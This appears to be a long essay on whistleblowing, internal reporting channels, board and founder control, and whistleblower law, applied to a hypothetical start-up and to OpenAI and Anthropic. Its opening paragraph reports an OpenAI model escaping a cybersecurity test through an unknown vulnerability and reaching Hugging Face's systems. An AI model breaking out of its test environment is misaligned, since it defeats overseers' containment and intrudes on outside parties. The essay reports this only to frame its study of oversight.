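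In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test by exploiting an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. Hawley said the company had been "reckless" to continue testing after it detected rogue behaviour, and that it had redacted many important details. He demanded documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October.

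These are a senator's accusations. But if OpenAI detected the behaviour and kept testing, its records should show who noticed it first, whom they told, how long that person took to answer and who decided to continue. They might also show whether anyone argued that a pause would let a competitor get ahead.

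## Reporting channels inside the company

A formal reporting channel lets an engineer raise a concern without depending on her own manager. It should also record who raised the concern, who examined it and what the company decided, which is roughly what Senator Hawley wanted from OpenAI. In the inequality, a good channel raises p, because the warning reaches someone who can act on it, and lowers r, because the company forbids retaliation or doesn't know whom to punish. But the company pays the people who run the channel, so a founder can weaken it at every step.

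### From report to outcome

Suppose the battery start-up has a hotline. The head of engineering has refused to postpone the demonstration flight, and the engineer decides to report the fire.

An engineer first has to know that the hotline exists and that it covers her concern. A hotline for illegal conduct won't help if her concern is a battery pack that burned on a test stand, since that isn't illegal. The founder can also discourage people from using the hotline without forbidding it, for example by telling new employees to bring any problem straight to him.

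She then decides whether to give her name. If only four people work at the test stand, the founder can probably guess who made the report anyway. After the company fired a colleague for a warning, the right side of her inequality was about 8.3 and the left side 6, so she kept quiet. If anonymity halves both r and S, the right side falls to about 4.1 and she speaks up. But nobody can ask an anonymous reporter how hot the pack got. If that makes her report half as likely to work, the left side falls to 3 and she keeps quiet again. A two-way line avoids much of this problem by letting an investigator question her without learning her name.

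After an engineer reports a safety concern, someone decides who should handle her report. The founder's staff can classify it as a technical disagreement and send it back to the head of engineering, who has already rejected her concern.

If the report gets past this stage, the company needs an investigator who understands batteries and is independent of the people the report criticises. In a start-up of 60 people, the lawyer, the HR manager and all the battery experts work for the founder. An outside investigator still depends on the founder for test data, and perhaps for the next contract.

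Response deadlines stop a company from leaving a report unanswered. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, and its criteria, which draw on international standards, include acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. The battery company could meet both deadlines and still fly before giving any feedback, because its funding round is five weeks away. The engineer needs someone who can hold the flight until the review ends.

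Finally, the company should tell the engineer what it found and let her appeal. If a founder cites confidentiality and tells her nothing, she and any colleagues she confided in will probably assume that the company did nothing. An appeal normally goes to the board of directors, which helps only if the board can overrule the founder.

### Companies that receive more reports

Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, Stubben and Welch found that more reports were "associated with fewer and lower amounts of government fines and material lawsuits". A busy hotline may therefore be a good sign, even if a manager sees it as a sign of trouble.

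Companies that receive more internal reports may face fewer lawsuits because the reports let them fix problems before anyone sues. But well-run companies may both hear more from their employees and break fewer rules. Suppose well-run companies receive 20 reports a year per 1,000 employees and face one lawsuit, while poorly run ones receive 10 reports and face three lawsuits. Companies with more reports would then face fewer lawsuits even if no report had ever prevented one.

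A bias also runs in the other direction, because companies with more misconduct have more to report. Companies whose hotlines get more reports should therefore face more lawsuits, but Stubben and Welch found that they face fewer. However, their evidence covers employees in general at listed companies, and fines and lawsuits are only a rough guide to physical danger.

Reporting through an internal channel can be risky for the employee. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites a figure that 95 percent of SEC-documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. The figure makes internal reporting look riskier than it is. About three quarters of the people who won SEC whistleblower awards had also tried internal channels first, so we would expect internal reporters to make up most of the retaliation cases anyway. A company also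 can't easily punish someone for reporting to a regulator if it doesn't know about the report.

### Channels for technical dissent

Hotlines work best for misconduct such as fraud or harassment, where an investigator can establish what somebody did. An engineer who thinks a battery needs another month of tests may not be accusing anyone. Nuclear regulation, spaceflight and aviation have developed other procedures for concerns like hers.

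The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long let its staff file what it calls a differing professional opinion. An employee who disagrees with an agency position explains why in writing. A panel that took no part in the original decision reviews the objection, and the employee can suggest panel members. A senior manager then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal.

Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that Diablo Canyon should not run until its owner had shown that the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The NRC rejected his argument and, in 2014, his appeal, but it had to answer him on the engineering. OceanGate, by contrast, never formally responded to Lochridge's report. However, the NRC has no product to sell and no investors, so it can consider objections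 that would threaten a start-up's survival.

An anonymous reporting system is of little use to engineers who need a decision within days. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. NASA created an anonymous safety reporting system after the accident. In 2003, while the shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers feared that a piece of foam had damaged its wing and asked for images, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard.

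The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them, such as whether a part may miss its specification. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

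NASA adopted a version of this, and in 2006 its chief engineer and head of safety both declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because of the risk from foam. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. The two officials did not fight the decision further because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin judged the risk correctly. Everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had accepted the risk.

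A start-up could give an engineer similar authority over its test flights, but this would achieve little if the founder could fire that engineer. OceanGate's director of engineering had something like this authority in 2019, when he refused to approve the hull, and the company fired him within months.

Aviation separates the people who receive reports from those who can punish the reporter. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The FAA set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began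 collecting the reports instead.

NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details from reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System before sharing them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have sent in about two million reports, so people evidently trust the system enough to use it. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to estimate, because the reports are voluntary and a rise may mean more hazards or more willingness to report them.

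A pilot who reports a confusing chart also doesn't threaten the airline's business, whereas the battery engineer's report could cost her company its funding. Confidentiality might protect her from retaliation, but it would not make her founder more willing to postpone the flight.

### What managers can do within a team

Most engineers will try their manager before any hotline. James Ball, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before they approach the media or legislators. If a manager deals with the first informal warning, the engineer may not need to take the concern further.

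The restaurant research suggests that managers should show interest in what employees tell them. Managers can also ask for warnings, since an engineer who is answering a question has less reason to fear being called a troublemaker. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest for risk culture, partly because it commits to interviewing engineering teams about early signs of risk and to holding regular safety drills.

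A manager can also decide before a test which result would postpone the flight. If the team has agreed that one fire in twelve tests means a postponement, the engineer only has to log the fire, which is part of her job, and doesn't have to challenge anybody. The founder can still waive the rule, but he has to do it openly, knowing the test result. This is an inference from how employees speak up, and it needs testing at start-ups.

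### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out one procedure for misconduct and a looser one for AI safety concerns.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the outcome with the appropriate manager. Barring special circumstances, the employee who made the report gets an update within 30 days. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, OpenAI may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

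At OpenAI, employees first raise safety concerns through ordinary discussion. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can take it to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which allows anonymous two-way communication. Compliance reviews the concern with experts and may pass it to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the employee when the review is over, but the procedure doesn't include the deadlines that OpenAI lists for misconduct.

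OpenAI opens an investigation when an employee reports that a colleague deliberately broke a safety policy, but a review when an employee reports that a model is dangerous even though everyone followed the policy. It has a reasonable case for the distinction, because informed people often disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and looking for a culprit won't settle that. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles such disagreements formally, with a panel, a written decision and an appeal, without accusing anyone of misconduct.

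OpenAI's review also has a narrow purpose. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If the chief executive has heard all the evidence and decides to release the model anyway, the review could end there, even if he is wrong.

OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it meant well, had sound reasons and debated it properly. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice in most workplaces. It may have more influence on an employee who admires the founder, since she will readily assume that he meant well and thought the decision through.

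The company's mission can also encourage employees to raise concerns. In an earlier version of the policy, OpenAI (2024) told employees that raising concerns would help "advance our mission to build AGI that benefits all humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the technology at the centre of OpenAI's story to investors. An employee could quote that version of the policy to a manager who called her disloyal.

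AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy and judged that the 2026 version at least partly met eight of them. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no separate route for complaints about senior leaders and no clear account of how independent Compliance is from executives.

OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Any employer needs an exception like this, or a poor performer could avoid criticism by filing a report. But the FAA's panel found that retaliation at Boeing could still occur through pay and rankings, and a manager could describe both as performance management.

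### Ratings of the other AI companies

AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their policies, and it rates their openness on three levels. At level 0, a company only discloses that it has a policy. At level 1, it publishes the policy, and at level 2, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received and what happened to the people who made them. The table on AIWI's campaign page lists only OpenAI at level 1, but it is out of date because Anthropic published a policy in December 2025.

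Anthropic's policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy covers violations of the law and other company rules. According to AIWI, reports under the December version went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and any report about him went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Both are co-founders, so an employee worried about the founders' judgement would have been reporting to one of them. In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible breaches.

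Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no full policy by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Google has a public code of conduct that prohibits retaliation. Meta shares its policy with staff and is developing a procedure for AI risks, under which reports would go to its Chief AI Officer, among others. The Chief AI Officer would presumably also be responsible for the models in question. xAI has said that employees can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies without retaliation.

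The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scored each company's policy on 29 items, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. A panel of experts also graded the companies on governance and accountability, which includes how they have treated whistleblowers.

| Company | Full policy public? | Policy score (out of 10) | Score for investigations (out of 10) | Governance grade |
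|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly | 5.7 | 3 | B |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | 5 | C- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 6 | C |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | 2 | D+ |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 | F |

Small differences between these scores mean little. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes it. Full marks on this item would raise its average to about 5.6. OpenAI also got full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI could not find that channel in the policy. Google's score depends partly on what Google told the institute, and AIWI cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies that ranked Google among the bottom three.

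All five companies scored zero both for monitoring retaliation in the year after an investigation and for measuring how well their reporting systems work. Meta received a lower grade because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir.

Stelling and colleagues reached very different results on what they call speak-up culture. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90 percent, Microsoft and xAI 75 percent, and OpenAI 25 percent. Anthropic got credit for anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a promise not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage employees from publicly raising safety concerns. xAI got credit for promising whistleblower protection in its safety framework. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but includes no commitment to non-retaliation. OpenAI makes that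 commitment in its separate policy, which this rating did not cover.

Both ratings mainly assess what companies have promised. Neither measures how many engineers have noticed a danger and reported it.

### Whether insiders trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers would automatically learn if an employee took training on internal whistleblowing.

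These accounts fit the earlier research on silence, in which people feared being labeled or damaging relationships more often than they feared punishment. But AIWI campaigns for better channels, doesn't state how many people it interviewed, and probably heard more from those with complaints. Its evidence shows that some insiders distrust the channels, but doesn't show how common that distrust is. AIWI is also running an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, of staff at six AI companies, but has not yet published results.

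OpenAI responded to the campaign by discussing its policy with AIWI. Transformer reports that another AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter. An employee of that company who heard about the letter might reasonably wonder how it would respond to a complaint from her.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that independent firms check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules, partly by interviewing staff. They cite research suggesting that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. They also warn that employees may censor themselves, which seems likely if a company lawyer sits in on the interview or the reviewer's notes go back to the founder.

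The Future of Life Institute suggests a more direct test, in which a company passes if at least 70 percent of staff agree in an anonymised survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. But a company where 90 of 100 employees work in sales could pass on their answers alone, even if all ten engineers at the test stand are afraid to speak.

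## Boards, investors and founder control

If the founder refuses to postpone the demonstration flight, the engineer's warning will work only if someone is able and willing to overrule him. In a venture-funded company, the board of directors normally has that power. It hires and fires the chief executive and approves large spending, new share issues and any sale of the company. A board that listens raises p in the inequality.

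### Shares, votes and board seats

Founders and employees usually hold common shares. Venture capitalists buy preferred shares, which let them take their money back first in a sale, or convert to common shares if that pays better. They often also negotiate vetoes over decisions such as a sale or a large investment. But Ewens and Malenko (2025) point out in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* that a veto can only block a decision. Investors who want to replace a founder need a majority on the board.

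Ewens and Malenko traced the boards of 7,780 American start-ups between 2002 and 2017, using commercial databases, their own checks and the forms that companies file when they sell shares privately. The average board had 4.5 members, of whom about two were investors, 1.7 were executives and 0.8 were independent, meaning they neither worked for the company nor had ties to its investors.

Control tends to move from founders to investors as a company raises money. At the first funding round, founders and other executives held most board seats at 47 percent of companies. At the second, 36 percent of companies had shared control, in which neither side has a majority and independent directors can break a tie. By the fourth, investors controlled 62 percent of boards.

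Founders have been keeping control for longer, however. Investors controlled 60 percent of boards after the second round at companies that first raised money in 2003, but only about 25 percent at those that first did so in 2013. Ewens and Malenko link this to the growing supply of capital, which lets founders bargain for better terms. They also found that investors were less likely to control boards in industries where cloud computing had made it cheaper to start a company.

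If ten funds want to invest in electric aircraft, the founder can choose one that lets him keep his majority. An exciting investor narrative could therefore leave the people who might act on a warning with less power. This is an inference, because Ewens and Malenko measured the supply of money, not the stories that attracted it.

Founders can also keep control through super-voting shares, which carry more than one vote each. Suppose the battery company has 50 million shares, and the founder's 10 million carry ten votes each. He owns 20 percent of the company but casts 100 million of the 140 million votes, or 71 percent. Unless investors have a contractual right to certain seats, he can replace any director who opposes him.

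Such shares used to be unusual. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that listed their shares in the US had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Why directors may not hear bad news

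Directors visit a start-up a few times a year and learn about it mostly from the founder. The founder can truthfully tell them that eleven of twelve packs passed and leave out what happened to the twelfth, and a director who trained in finance may not think to ask about it.

Some directors also have reasons not to ask. Pollman (2019) argues in *Startup Governance* that investors and founders both need the valuation to keep rising. If it halves, the company has to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Pollman thinks directors will pay for monitoring when they see a threat to a profitable sale or listing, and will otherwise put growth first. She cites a study in which companies that later listed their shares took an average of six years to become serious about governance.

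Investors also compete for the best companies. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, said in 2018 that some of the best venture capitalists used to storm into boardrooms, but "if you get a reputation like that you won't win the next deal". The chief executive of the property company Redfin complained that investors neglect their duties as directors to stay on good terms with founders. A director who makes the battery founder postpone his flight could lose the chance to invest in his next round, and other founders may hear about it.

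Many investors are also short of time. Pollman cites a count of 24 venture capitalists who each sat on the boards of at least nine technology start-ups, including one who sat on 18.

Employees rather than directors prompted the investigations at Uber and Theranos. Pollman cautions that nobody knows how common such failures are, since the public hears of them mainly through leaks and legal action.

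### Palmer and Weiss on misconduct in new ventures

Donald Palmer and Tim Weiss argue that start-ups are especially vulnerable to misconduct, and only partly because of dishonest founders. According to UC Davis' *The Dark Side of Startups*, which summarises their research, a grander vision attracts more money and puts the venture under more pressure to fulfil it. Start-ups also have few formal controls and lack the kind of oversight that governs professions such as medicine and engineering. Their culture celebrates breaking rules, so employees may struggle to tell when optimism has become deception. They can excuse a false claim by thinking of the good they expect the product to do.

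Personal ties make this worse. Early investors may back a company because they know the founder, then join its board and have to monitor someone they like in a field they may not understand.

Palmer and Weiss's main example is the Theranos board, which included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. Neither was an expert in medical technology. Directors had their money and reputations at stake, and both Shultz and Kissinger backed Holmes over the whistleblowers.

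According to Carreyrou's book, two executives warned a Theranos director in 2008 that the company's revenue projections were unrealistic. The directors decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, but she talked them out of it in about two hours, and both executives soon lost their jobs. In late 2013 she gave her own shares 100 votes each, which left her with nearly all the votes. The directors could still have dismissed her after that, but she could have replaced them.

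Palmer and Weiss drew on cases that became public, and they suspect that many more remain hidden. They may be right, but public cases can't establish that. Dyck and colleagues' study of venture fraud better supports Palmer and Weiss's emphasis on circumstances.

### When investors or founders want caution

Investors lose money if a hidden defect destroys the company, so they should often want to hear about the fire. The fund in the earlier example needs $265 million from one company. Suppose that company is the battery company, and that flying now carries a 20 percent chance of a crash that makes the stake worthless. The stake is then worth an average of 0.8 × $265 million, or $212 million.

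| Decision | Chance of a crash | Value of the stake without a crash | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly now | 20 percent | $265 million | $212 million |
| Test for a month | 5 percent | $255 million | $242 million |
| Test for a year while a rival wins customers | 5 percent | $150 million | $143 million |

The fund gains from a month of tests but loses from a year, even though both prevent the same number of crashes. With these numbers, it should accept any delay that lowers the value of a successful company by less than about 16 percent. The passengers' lives affect the calculation only through the share price. An engineer who asks investors for a short, specific test is therefore more likely to get their support than one who says the whole design needs another year.

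Investors sometimes confront founders. Benchmark sued Uber's co-founder and former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, accusing him of concealing "gross mismanagement". The settlement restructured the board and let Benchmark sell some of its shares. Pollman notes that Benchmark complained as a deceived investor even though its board seat made it partly responsible for finding out what was going on. She also cites research by Bernstein and colleagues, who found that venture capitalists' visits to their companies led to more innovation and more successful sales and listings. Visits might help investors notice defects too, but the research didn't measure that.

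Founder control can also protect safety work. Founders often understand the technology better than investors, which is one reason economists give for leaving them in charge early. A founder who wants another year of tests can also refuse investors who want revenue now. Ritter's figures suggest that such control doesn't usually ruin shareholders. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But perhaps only the most promising companies can get investors to accept weaker voting rights, and returns don't measure whether anyone listened to the engineers.

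Control makes the outcome depend more on the founder. At OceanGate it protected Rush from the people who wanted him to stop.

### Remedies

**Independent directors with technical knowledge.** Start-ups mostly appoint independent directors for reasons other than technical knowledge, though a battery expert on the board would know that one fire in twelve tests is alarming. Ewens and Malenko found that independent directors mediate between founders and investors, then act more as advisers in later years. These directors were 19 percent more likely to join at the first funding round if one of the investors had a record of replacing chief executives. They also depend on the company for information and may be friends of the founder. Pollman cites a 2017 review of 30 prominent private technology companies, only about half of which had any independent directors. SpaceX, whose rockets can kill people,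 had none. Studies have not firmly linked independent boards to higher profits, and there is no evidence that they lead engineers to report more dangers.

**Private meetings between directors and engineers** would let directors hear about a fire without relying on the founder. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the engineer's concern reaches the board, a 60 percent chance that the directors then understand it, and a 50 percent chance that they then overrule the founder. Multiplying these gives a p of 0.15, so the left side of the inequality is 3, below the 5 on the right, and she stays silent. If a director comes to the test stand and asks her, the first chance rises to 100 percent and p to 0.3. The left side is then 6, and she speaks. The director should choose whom to meet, because otherwise the founder will send his most loyal employees, and should meet everyone on a small team,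 so that the founder can't guess who mentioned the fire. The meetings would be inexpensive, and researchers could easily test them by having only some of a fund's directors hold them.

Investors could pay a laboratory to test the packs before they buy shares. The laboratory has to choose the packs itself and test enough of them. If one pack in twelve catches fire, a laboratory that tests twelve has a 35 percent chance of seeing no fire. To be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one, it would need to test 35. Investors should not accept a demonstration like the ones at Theranos instead. Testing would also help the engineer, because the founder has less to gain from hiding a fire that the laboratory will probably find. But an investor who asks for six weeks of tests may lose the deal to a competitor who asks for none.

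Ewens and Malenko treat the power to block decisions as a weak form of control, because it doesn't let investors initiate any. It may be enough for safety, because the engineer only needs someone to stop the flight. A safety committee that must approve each first flight could delay it without dismissing the founder or winning an argument about the company's future. The committee would need its own access to test results, and its members would need protection from removal by the founder, which OceanGate's director of engineering lacked.

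**Public-benefit and trust structures.** Directors of an ordinary company answer mainly to its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the interests of people the company's conduct affects and a public purpose written into its charter. This gives directors who want to delay a launch a legal defence, but it doesn't oblige them to delay. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests, so an engineer or passenger without such a stake could not. A trust goes further by letting people with no financial stake choose directors. Few companies have tried this, and nobody has compared their responses to warnings with those of similar companies.

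### Who could act on a warning at Anthropic

If an engineer at Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in a model and the chief executive decided to release the model anyway, ordinary shareholders couldn't help her. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, however many shares the public buys. Investors still paid $81.3 billion in the November listing, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports.

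The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, Lichtenberg explains, the votes on their share follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* says the share is meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholder pressure. That could let them delay a profitable model, but it doesn't help an engineer who disagrees with them.

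An engineer who wanted a release delayed over a safety concern would need the board's support. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Those directors could order a delay or dismiss the chief executive, and if they ignored a serious warning, the trust could replace them. The trustees can't stop a release directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them any authority over strategy or daily management.

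A trust with the right to choose a majority of a company's board may not have a majority in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post about the company before its listing, loops (2026) counts seven board seats, four of which the trust can fill. One of those four was vacant in October 2026. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie.

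The trust also needs people who can judge a technical warning. Its four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They could certainly question an expert, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks set up for good governance rather than AI safety. He also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The trust agreement is not public, according to loops, so an engineer can't easily check how secure the trustees' powers are.

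### Who could act on a warning at OpenAI

OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, received only about a quarter of the shares in OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models, but it appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. In agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI accepted that directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

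An engineer at OpenAI therefore has a more direct route than one at Anthropic. Under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, the Compliance team may pass her report to this committee, which can stop the release without replacing anybody. At the time of the reorganisation, every member of the Foundation's board, including Sam Altman, also sat on the Group's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. If she thinks the Group's directors have ignored her and appeals to the Foundation's board, she would mostly be appealing to the same people.

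| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders' votes normally decide the rest | The Foundation |
| Who can stop a release if the chief executive objects? | The board | The board or the Safety and Security Committee |
| Who can replace directors who ignore a warning? | The trust, for the directors it elects | The Foundation |

*Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing, probably until 2027. After a listing, OpenAI's directors would also have to answer to public shareholders when a safety problem threatens a release.

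Legal power may not be enough at either company. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors who dismiss a popular founder over an engineer's safety warning will have to persuade employees that the danger is real, and to do that they may need the engineer's permission to share her evidence.

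## Legal protection and rewards for reporting outside

If the founder, the hotline and the board all ignore the engineer, she can still take her test results to a government agency. Whistleblower laws mostly change the right side of her inequality. A company that expects a lawsuit may retaliate less often, which lowers r. Compensation lowers L, her loss from retaliation. Some laws also offer a reward, which adds a term to the left side.

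After the company fired a colleague for raising a warning, the right side was about 8.3 and the left side was 6. If a law gave her an even chance of recovering everything she lost, her expected loss L would fall from 40 to 20 and the right side would fall to about 4.6, so she would speak up. S would stay the same, because a court can't make her colleagues like her again. For the law to protect her, it also has to cover her employer, the danger she reports and the person she tells.

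### Laws written for financial fraud

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private-sector employees. Congress has protected them one industry at a time, often after a scandal. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the financial crisis.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It also covers contractors of listed companies, but generally not private start-ups. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the law may protect staff of publicly traded companies with AI products. Anthropic's employees therefore probably gained this protection when the company went public, if not before, while OpenAI's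 still have to rely on other protections.

Dodd-Frank also covers securities law violations at private companies, because a founder who lies to venture capitalists while selling them shares can commit securities fraud. The SEC charged Theranos and Holmes with fraud in 2018, although Theranos had never listed its shares. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a person whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects.

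Dodd-Frank also forbids retaliation, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, had told senior managers about suspected violations and lost his job before he contacted the SEC.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids contracts that stop people from reporting to the agency, as well as threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement for that purpose. It applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. Debevoise reports that the SEC now puts less emphasis on enforcing this rule.

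| | Listed company | Private start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for telling only a manager about securities fraud | Yes, under Sarbanes-Oxley | Generally none under these laws |
| Protection for telling the SEC | Yes, under both laws | Yes, under Dodd-Frank |
| Possible reward from the SEC | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on contracts that impede reports to the SEC | Yes | Yes |

Telling a manager first, as most companies ask, therefore gives an engineer at a private start-up the least protection under these laws.

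Neither law mentions battery fires, but if the founder hides the fire and tells investors that the packs are "ready to fly", he may be committing fraud, which the engineer can report. A bold investor narrative can therefore give her legal protection that she might lack if the founder had been frank. An AI company that has warned investors of catastrophe has not deceived them just by building a dangerous model, though it could still mislead them about a particular fault. This is an inference from how the laws work, and a real case would depend heavily on exactly what the company told investors.

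### Whether rewards bring out more reports

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees made about 17 percent of the detections, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In 82 percent of the cases where employees came forward by name, they lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

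Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but 14 percent in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales attribute much of the difference to financial rewards. Health care companies often bill the government, and the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent bills and keep a share of the money recovered. But health care differs from other industries in many other ways, so the comparison alone can't establish that rewards caused the difference.

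Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) offer better evidence of cause and effect in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. They studied the effects of court decisions that strengthened the financial incentives to sue under the False Claims Act. After those decisions, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them. A larger share also ended in settlements. If the money had mainly attracted people with worthless claims, both shares should have fallen.

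Both studies concern fraud, which produces money that can be shared as a reward, whereas a danger that has not yet harmed anyone usually does not.

The reward may also be too uncertain to sway the battery engineer. Suppose the SEC collects $10 million from her company and awards her 20 percent, or $2 million, as much as her shares are worth on paper. Her expected loss from retaliation was $200,000, so she would need a 10 percent chance of the award to offset it. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or about one for every 530 tips. At those odds her expected reward is less than $4,000. This ratio is only a rough guide to her chances, because many of the awards were for tips from earlier years and a tip with test logs attached should do much better than average. But the SEC pays awards only out of what it collects, and a start-up may have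 spent its investors' money by the time the SEC wins.

### Thirty whistleblowers

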